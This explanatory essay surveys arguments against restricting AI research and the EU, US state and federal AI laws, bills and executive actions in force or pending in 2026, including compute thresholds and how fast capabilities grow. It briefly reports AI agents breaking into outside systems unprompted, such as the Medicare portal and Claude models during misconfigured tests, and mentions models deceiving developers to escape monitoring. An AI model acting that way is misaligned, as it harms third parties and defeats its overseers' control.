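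The compute needed for training is also falling. In 2024 researchers associated with Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, about 450 chips could do the work of the 29,000 after four years, and seven could do it after eight. If AI is speeding up research, as METR found at Anthropic, the number of chips needed could fall faster.

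McGinnis was right that armies want AI, and he is probably right that no great power will abandon it alone. For now he looks wrong about verification at the frontier, because inspectors would be looking for huge data centres, which are harder to hide than garages. A government could also enforce limits on the few domestic companies that own them. His pessimism about verification still holds for small-scale work on new ideas and for modified copies of released models. A treaty on chips could therefore slow frontier research for some years, but it couldn't stop all AI research.

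### Competition with China

McGinnis wrote mainly about rogue states in 2010, but by 2017 the usual example was China. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Musk's speech to the US governors, argued that the United States would lose its military advantage if it slowed American research. The article added that malevolent AI is more likely to come from less free societies, where researchers face less criticism for building it.

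The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The same day, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Each country can cite the other's models as a reason to keep developing its own.

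The strength of this objection depends on how long a rule would delay American developers. If Chinese developers are some months behind, an American pause of a year could use up the whole lead. A mandatory two-week test would delay each model by at most two weeks. A requirement to guard model weights might even protect the lead, since a rival that steals a model gets the results of the training for almost nothing. The Law & Liberty article misses these differences because it treats slowing AI and having the government direct it as "much the same thing".

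China's record on AI safety is mixed, though opponents of restriction often assume that it would ignore the danger. The Straits Times traces the official concern to a September 2024 safety framework, issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator, which raised the possibility that future AI might copy itself and seek power. A revision a year later added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. They require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and they reserve the final decision for the user.

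China went further in November 2026, at least in public statements. On 3 November an official at its economic planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news outlet Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (财新网, 2026). China still has no single national AI law. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). 青原 warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that AI might come to threaten human survival.

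Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*, the essay does not call for slowing down. It recommends that governments let industry experiment within firm red lines. It also blames unilateral export controls, among other things, for destroying the trust that joint risk assessment would need. So the chip controls that make verification practical are also one of China's grievances. In an earlier commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, 钟 (2026) wrote that refusing to develop AI was not an option, and faulted the European Union for strict rules that hamper innovation and the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

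Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". But *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, and that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

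All this makes it harder to claim that talking to China is pointless, but it is much weaker evidence on whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres, as a treaty limiting research would require.

### No new rules, or rules on uses only

The Shenzhen understanding concerns a use of AI, and plenty of people who oppose restricting research accept rules on uses. McGinnis, for example, wanted the law of war's ban on deliberately harming civilians to apply fully to robots. He thought the requirement of proportionate force might even become stricter, because an army needs less force to protect a machine than to protect a soldier.

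Andrew Ng argues for regulating applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. This distinction is harder to apply to models that no customer has used, which caused some of the harm in 2026. But a company that sets an unreleased agent to work on the open internet is using it, so someone who accepts rules on uses could consistently accept rules on this kind of use.

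Others want no new rules at all. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that companies should build AI as fast as they can, and that existing laws already forbid most of the bad things people might do with it. Existing laws deal fairly well with a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but less well with an AI agent that breaks into a government website without being told to, because the main US law against computer intrusion targets people who gain access intentionally.

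### Acting too early

Some opponents accept that AI could be dangerous but think nobody understands the danger well enough yet to write rules. They worry that early rules will be based on bad guesses and prove hard to change. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag and set a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind. It relaxed the flag requirement in 1878, but the speed limits applied to light motor cars until 1896.

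The best reply to the case for waiting is that its strength depends on the rule. It is weak against disclosure rules, which reduce the ignorance that is the reason for waiting. It is stronger against a detailed design standard, which might do what Yudkowsky feared in 2001 and make everyone copy a method that doesn't work. Lawmakers can give a rule an expiry date, though they could easily renew it out of habit. They may also be unable to define and update rules quickly enough.

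### Who can afford the rules

Evidence from privacy law suggests that compliance costs favour large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics as the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week the sites' use of these suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15%, and the market had become 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. By the end of the year the effects had faded overall but persisted in advertising.

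A compute threshold would address much of this objection for AI. If compliance costs $2 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run and nothing to the cost of a university project below the threshold. But a newcomer that had just raised enough money for its first large run would still have to pay for compliance.

A threshold also does nothing to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics suspect the same motive behind Altman's 2023 request for licensing. But capture could as easily produce a weak regulator as a strict one, since the industry is not united behind strict rules. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a network of campaign groups, with more than $100 million,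 to support candidates friendly to AI development.

### Delayed benefits

Andreessen has also written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI will speed up medicine and make roads safer. Suppose advanced AI would prevent one million deaths a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to a million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 8,000.

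People who put the risk of extinction at several percent will think that threshold is easily met. But the calculation assumes that delay reduces the risk. If a less careful developer caught up in the meantime, the chance of disaster might not fall, and the million people would have died without making anyone safer. Someone who accepts McGinnis's argument will therefore reject the delay even if they share Yudkowsky's fears.

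### Obstacles to safety research

Restrictions can also hinder people trying to make AI safe. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. Those restrictions were on the models rather than on research, but a law requiring similar limits everywhere could leave defenders without good tools.

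Something like this happened with encryption. In the 1990s, US export rules led software makers to ship deliberately weakened encryption abroad. In 2015, long after the rules had loosened, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use the weakened encryption.

A related worry is that a pause in training would leave safety researchers studying outdated models. The researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that alignment research needs feedback from increasingly capable systems. Supporters of a pause can answer that researchers are nowhere near understanding existing models. That seems right, and those models would all remain available under a ban on larger training runs. But methods developed on them may not carry over to much more capable models, and a pause would prevent researchers from finding out.

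### Code as speech

In the United States, some restrictions on research would also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The leading example again comes from encryption. As a graduate student in Berkeley, California, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The government classed such software as a munition and told him he needed an export licence, so he sued in 1995.

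A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In May 1999, an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it happens. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse licenses, and applicants had no right to a prompt court hearing.

The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the remaining claims in 2003. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, although a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

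A law that made researchers get a licence before publishing an AI paper, or the code for a new training method, would probably face the same objection. Model weights are a harder case because they consist of billions of numbers that no reader can follow, and a court might see them more as a machine part than as a text. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting it because the law was aimed at what the program did. A limit on training runs is even further from a limit on speech, since it restricts what a company does with chips and electricity.

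Disclosure rules also carry a constitutional risk, because they force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court sided with the social network X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law requiring an AI company to report its test scores and accidents would be easier to defend than one requiring it to say whether it thinks its models are dangerous.

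## Which stages of AI work the laws and bills reach

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before training an AI model. Most of the duties in force begin when a model is released. The main exception is a California law that also makes the largest developers account for the risks of models they use internally. The US Congress has passed none of the several proposals before it that would go further, including one that would put government testers inside the companies.

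AI laboratories have to obey ordinary law. For example, a team that trains a model on hospital records must follow medical privacy rules. But laws written specifically for AI apply to only a handful of companies before they release a model, and they cover almost no academic research.

### Europe's research exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A university can therefore keep the scientific exemption indefinitely, while a company building a commercial product is exempt until launch.

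The pre-market exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tests an experimental agent on live websites might lose it. Losing it may not change much, because the Act's detailed rules for such tests apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Providers must document how they built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must also test such a model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

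One of these duties can apply before release. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, and companies usually know how much compute they plan to use. Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice also promise to assess the most serious risks both during and after development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

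The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and make it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are strong powers over products, but they give the Commission little control over a model that a company never offers to anyone.

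The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay barely affects frontier research, which those duties were never meant to cover.

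China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly exempt companies and institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

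Two provisions apply to models that no customer has used. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a training run or a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that hides an incident or breaks its own framework, but the company writes that framework and can include little detail. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI complies with the law through a document that describes its practices in cursory terms.

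California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but most of the categories require death or physical injury. Theft of a model's weights, for example, triggers the duty only if someone is hurt. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can trigger it without an injury, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal while SB 53 was in force, but it injured nobody and, as far as is known, deceived no one at OpenAI, so on a plain reading of the law the company didn't have to report the break-in to California.

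New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal before signing the bill. The law now closely resembles California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also keep the state informed about who owns them.

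Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fine as New York's law, and it also requires large developers to hire independent auditors. The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three states' measures, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that it has since become law.

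Bullock doubts that the Illinois audits will work as written. The company chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The law requires "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards, but it doesn't explicitly let any state agency write more detailed rules. Financial audits have the same conflict of interest, but regulators license financial auditors and inspect their work.

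### What the White House has done

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Much of the order concerns the government's own computer defences. The part about frontier models, as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), tells agencies to do two things within 60 days:

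- Set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

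The order places no obligations on developers. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bullock explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Nearly three weeks later, the department cleared the way for their return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

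On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, and Altman said publicly that the government had asked for this. Officials approved a broad launch in July. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. It objects to the secret criteria and the lack of court review, which would let a president block one company's model and approve a competitor's. Bullock, who is less hostile to the administration, also thinks officials improvised with powers not designed for AI.

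They are right about releases, even though the order states otherwise. A company that has seen the government shut off a rival's best product will find it hard to refuse a request. There is much less evidence that officials control training or internal use. US export law may give them one way to do so, since it can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export. An order like the one in June could in principle keep a company's own foreign engineers away from an unreleased model.

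On 29 September, Trump signed a later accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX that covers the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Trump also signed a separate executive order that day, which *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) explains only makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI.

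### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The current round of bills in Congress began in June with a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long wanted to override state AI laws, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted more oversight. Members circulate a discussion draft for comment before formally introducing a bill.

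The draft borrowed heavily from California's law. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold and required developers' public frameworks to cover decisions about internal use. Developers would have reported incidents to CAISI, and an incident could qualify even if no one was hurt, but the draft left out California's category for models that deceive their developers. It also included a separate confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from a company's own use of its models.

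The audits would have been stricter than those in Illinois. Every six months, a large developer would have had to let a licensed outside organisation check its compliance and judge whether it was doing enough about catastrophic risk. The auditors would have had a right to see unredacted records, subject to the developer's reasonable security rules. METR had no such right at Anthropic. CAISI could have ordered extra audits after an incident, and the Commerce Department would have written rules on conflicts of interest. But Bullock points out that the draft didn't clearly say what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, so a company could have been fined for refusing to hire an auditor but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings.

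The draft also covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, which could have exempted important companies that do research but sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product in 2025 when investors valued it at $32 billion. The state laws place some duties on anyone who trains a large enough model, whatever their revenue.

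In return for these federal rules, the draft would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still have regulated how companies sell and use AI. A year earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a much broader ten-year freeze.

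It was unclear exactly which laws the freeze would have covered. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois were the obvious targets. A state rule on chatbots for children might have survived if it governed how companies offered them, but perhaps not if it required a change in training. Bullock thought a court would probably read the freeze more broadly than its defenders did, and called the draft the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance as written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

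Obernolte and Trahan then turned one part of the draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. They introduced it on 23 July with duties that varied by developer size, including audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks. According to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, they had narrowed the freeze to the catastrophic risks the bill covered. That protected state laws on privacy and child safety but would presumably still have displaced much of SB 53. The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action.

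Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version would let the government block dangerous models and would not override stronger state laws. Six months earlier, the main House proposal would have suspended state laws on AI development.

### The stricter proposals, and Anthropic's

The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

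The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, reaches much further into research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could require a developer to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

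Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

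Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Requiring a court's agreement would guard against the favouritism that the Center for American Progress fears. But the government would find it hard to prove that a catastrophe was imminent while a model was still in training.

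The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Stage it reaches | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | In force | Providers on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Mainly release | Making a provider withdraw or recall a model |
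| California SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties above $500m revenue | Internal use and release | Fines up to $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Much as in California | Internal use and release | Fines up to $3m for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Much as in California | Internal use and release | Compulsory outside audits, with fines up to $3m |
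| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Developers that volunteer | Development and the weeks before release | None |
| September accord | Signed, voluntary | Six companies | Internal controls | None |
| Great American AI Act | June discussion draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $50m revenue | Development, internal use and release | Audits every six months, with fines up to $1m a day |
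| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not passed | Frontier developers | Development and release | Blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Not passed | Developers of advanced models | Release | Refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Development, internal use and release | Emergency halts and limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed | Developers of superintelligence or its listed precursors | Development | Prohibition |
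| Anthropic's bill | Leaked, under revision | Frontier developers | Unclear for internal use | Blocking a model through a court |

### A model that stays inside the company

To see how these rules differ, suppose a San Francisco company earns $3 billion a year from an older chatbot. It trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and decides not to release it. Four hundred engineers use the model to write software and design its successor. In the second month, one of the company's AI agents breaks into a hospital's server and copies some files. In the third month, a thief steals the model's weights. Nobody is hurt in either incident.

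In California, the company must already have a public framework that covers internal use, and it must send the state regular summaries of the risks. It doesn't have to publish a report on the model itself, because SB 53 requires one only when a developer makes a model available to others. SB 53 probably doesn't require it to report the break-in or the theft either, since neither caused an injury, but data breach laws might still apply.

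New York's law adds little. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a model developed and used only in San Francisco may fall outside it. If the Illinois law applies to the company, an auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework but couldn't make it stop using the model.

The EU would probably have no say. The Act's preamble says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that a model that writes most of the chatbot's code is essential to the chatbot, which the company sells in Europe. It is unclear whether a court would accept that argument.

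The 30-day period in the White House's voluntary framework runs back from a planned release to partners, and this company has no such release planned. The company could still ask the NSA whether the model qualifies. If it had signed the September accord, it would have promised to hire an auditor, but breaking that promise would not be illegal.

The pending proposals would treat the company very differently:

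- Under the June draft, it would have faced an audit every six months and had to report catastrophic risks from internal use. It would probably have had to report the theft of the weights too, within 15 days.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also bring in outside auditors. Its power to block dangerous models would matter here only if it covers internal use as well as release.
- The MONITOR Act's licence would never come into play, because the company never asks to release anything.
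- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the engineers could start using it. CAISI could also limit how much of the successor's design the company handed over to AI.
- The Sanders and Casar bill would make the model illegal if it had one of the listed traits, whether or not anyone outside ever used it.

For models intended for release to customers, the MONITOR Act is stricter than California's law, but a company worried about a refusal could avoid it by keeping its most capable model in-house.

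The results also depend on the company's revenue and the compute used to build the model. If the company had no revenue, SB 53 would still require it to report critical incidents, but it would not need a framework or have to send summaries, and the law's fines would not apply. The June draft's rules for frontier developers would not have covered it. If the company had built an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none of the three state laws would apply to that model, regardless of the company's revenue.

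## Whether rules can keep pace with AI research

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that rules on AI development would be very hard to enforce, because AI is hard to define and research on it is discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque. A law that applies above 10²⁶ FLOP avoids the first problem, since it doesn't have to say what counts as AI.

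Scherer called AI research "discreet" because it needs little visible equipment. A nuclear plant is hard to hide, but anyone with a laptop could contribute to an AI project from a dorm room. Modifying an open-weight model is still discreet, but training a frontier model no longer is, a change Scherer partly expected. He cited an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, some 30 times more than the best supercomputer of 2015. If computing power proved crucial, he thought, only governments and large companies might be able to build strong AI for many years. A cluster of 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips now performs about 10¹⁹ operations per second, although AI chips do simpler arithmetic than supercomputers.

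"Diffuse" research involves people who are far apart and may not share an employer. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries made 19 changes to it. Most frontier models, however, are each built by employees of a single company, which a government can identify and fine.

"Discrete" describes parts that different people designed at different times without coordinating. Even frontier AI systems are still built from such parts. Developers use open-source software and other firms' chips, and a company can train a rival's open-weight model further. A regulator then has to decide who developed the result. The European Commission's guidance treats the second company as a new provider if modifying the model took more than about a third of the original training compute.

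"Opaque" means outsiders can't see how a system works. Mechanics understand how a car's 30,000 or so parts fit together, but much AI code was secret. The problem is worse now because even developers can't read most of what a trained network has learned. Developers can also withhold what they do know, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

Regulators can now find out who is doing frontier research and where, which Scherer feared they would be unable to do. But they still struggle to learn what the research has produced.

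AI is still hard to define. Scherer found eight definitions in the leading textbook. Defining AI by the tasks it performs fails because people stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. The computer scientist John McCarthy complained that as soon as a system works, "no one calls it AI anymore". Defining AI by its pursuit of goals is too broad, since a stamping machine arguably has the goal of stamping. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that do things which would require intelligence if a person did them, which he admitted was circular.

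Lawmakers who want to regulate AI have to define it. Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2025), in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, cite an Idaho law that defines generative AI as any algorithm or model that creates content such as text or images. Under that definition, a program that fills in form letters might count as generative AI.

### Certification in exchange for lower liability

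Scherer proposed a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Companies would want certification because it would reduce their liability. If an uncertified AI agent did $50 million of damage, the victim could collect the full amount from the developer, the seller or the operator without proving that anyone was negligent, and those companies would then have to divide the bill among themselves. If the agency had certified the agent, the victim would have to prove negligence. A public fund would pay victims who won their case against companies that had gone bankrupt.

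Parts of the scheme address the problem of pace. The agency could change its testing rules immediately and take public comments afterwards. New versions of a certified system would get a shorter review, much as generic drugs do. But the legislature, the slowest institution involved, would have to ratify any change to the definition of AI, which would determine what the agency could regulate.

His testing rules are still useful. Developers could test uncertified systems without facing the harsher liability if they kept the tests closed, for example by staying off networked computers. During Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The exemption would not have covered those models, and Anthropic would have been liable for any damage.

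Certification looks harder than it did in 2016. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and each update could raise a dispute about whether the certificate still applies. The agency would also need tests that distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. Lawsuits can't compensate for a catastrophe that bankrupts everyone responsible, and Scherer accepted that if AI posed such a risk, compulsory approval like that for medicines might be necessary.

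### How a compute threshold works and fails

Engineers can fairly easily estimate in advance the compute needed to train a language model. They multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six, because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts that parameter. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, engineers count only those.

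If a rule applies above a set amount of training compute, a company can know before training whether it will be covered, and an official can check the company's answer against its chips and electricity bills. No one has to define intelligence to apply the rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law now uses the same threshold.

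Wallsten and colleagues call such thresholds arbitrary and doubt that compute is the right thing to measure. They are right that nothing special happens at 10²⁶, but a speed limit is arbitrary in the same way and is still useful because speed is closely related to danger. The relationship between compute and ability keeps changing, which is the more serious problem.

If training became three times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need a ninth as much in two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A developer could then build an equally capable model while staying well below California's threshold.

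Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023. Anthropic redacted more recent estimates for the company from METR's report, but METR thought progress there had roughly doubled in speed and that faster growth in compute didn't explain it. If better methods account for the whole change, the halving time might now be four months or less.

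| Assumed rate | FLOP needed two years later | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Halves every 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Efficiency triples every year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Halves every 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Halves every 4 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A fixed compute threshold would still cover the best models of 2028, because developers keep increasing the compute they use. But it would not cover a model that matches the best of 2026 and was trained with compute below the threshold. That may be acceptable if defences have improved by then, but not if the concern is help with building a biological weapon, which remains dangerous even after better models come out.

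If training efficiency triples every year, the threshold has to fall to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP after six years to keep covering models with a given ability. A training run of that size costs around $190,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, so the rule would then cover university laboratories and small start-ups, which a threshold is supposed to exempt.

Thresholds based on training compute also do not count compute used after training. Since 2024, developers have improved results on hard problems by letting models reason at length before they answer. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one with a million tokens of reasoning takes about a thousand times more. The second answer may be much better, but a training threshold does not distinguish between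 them because the model's training compute is the same.

Developers can also train a new model on the best answers of an old one. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to produce this synthetic data. California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data.

Legislators expected that some rules would need updating. The European Commission can change its threshold for systemic risk without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

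### What an 18-month delay costs

Even a well-drafted rule takes time to come into force. Suppose a rule takes 18 months, and some ability of AI systems doubles every four months. That ability will double four and a half times before the rule applies, making it about 23 times (2^4.5) greater than when the rule was written.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure of this kind of growth, the "time horizon". METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than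 a person.

METR (2026) first found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 it recalculated with more long tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. At that rate the horizon grows 18-fold in 18 months, compared with sixfold at the older rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the 18-month increase would still be between 14-fold and 25-fold.

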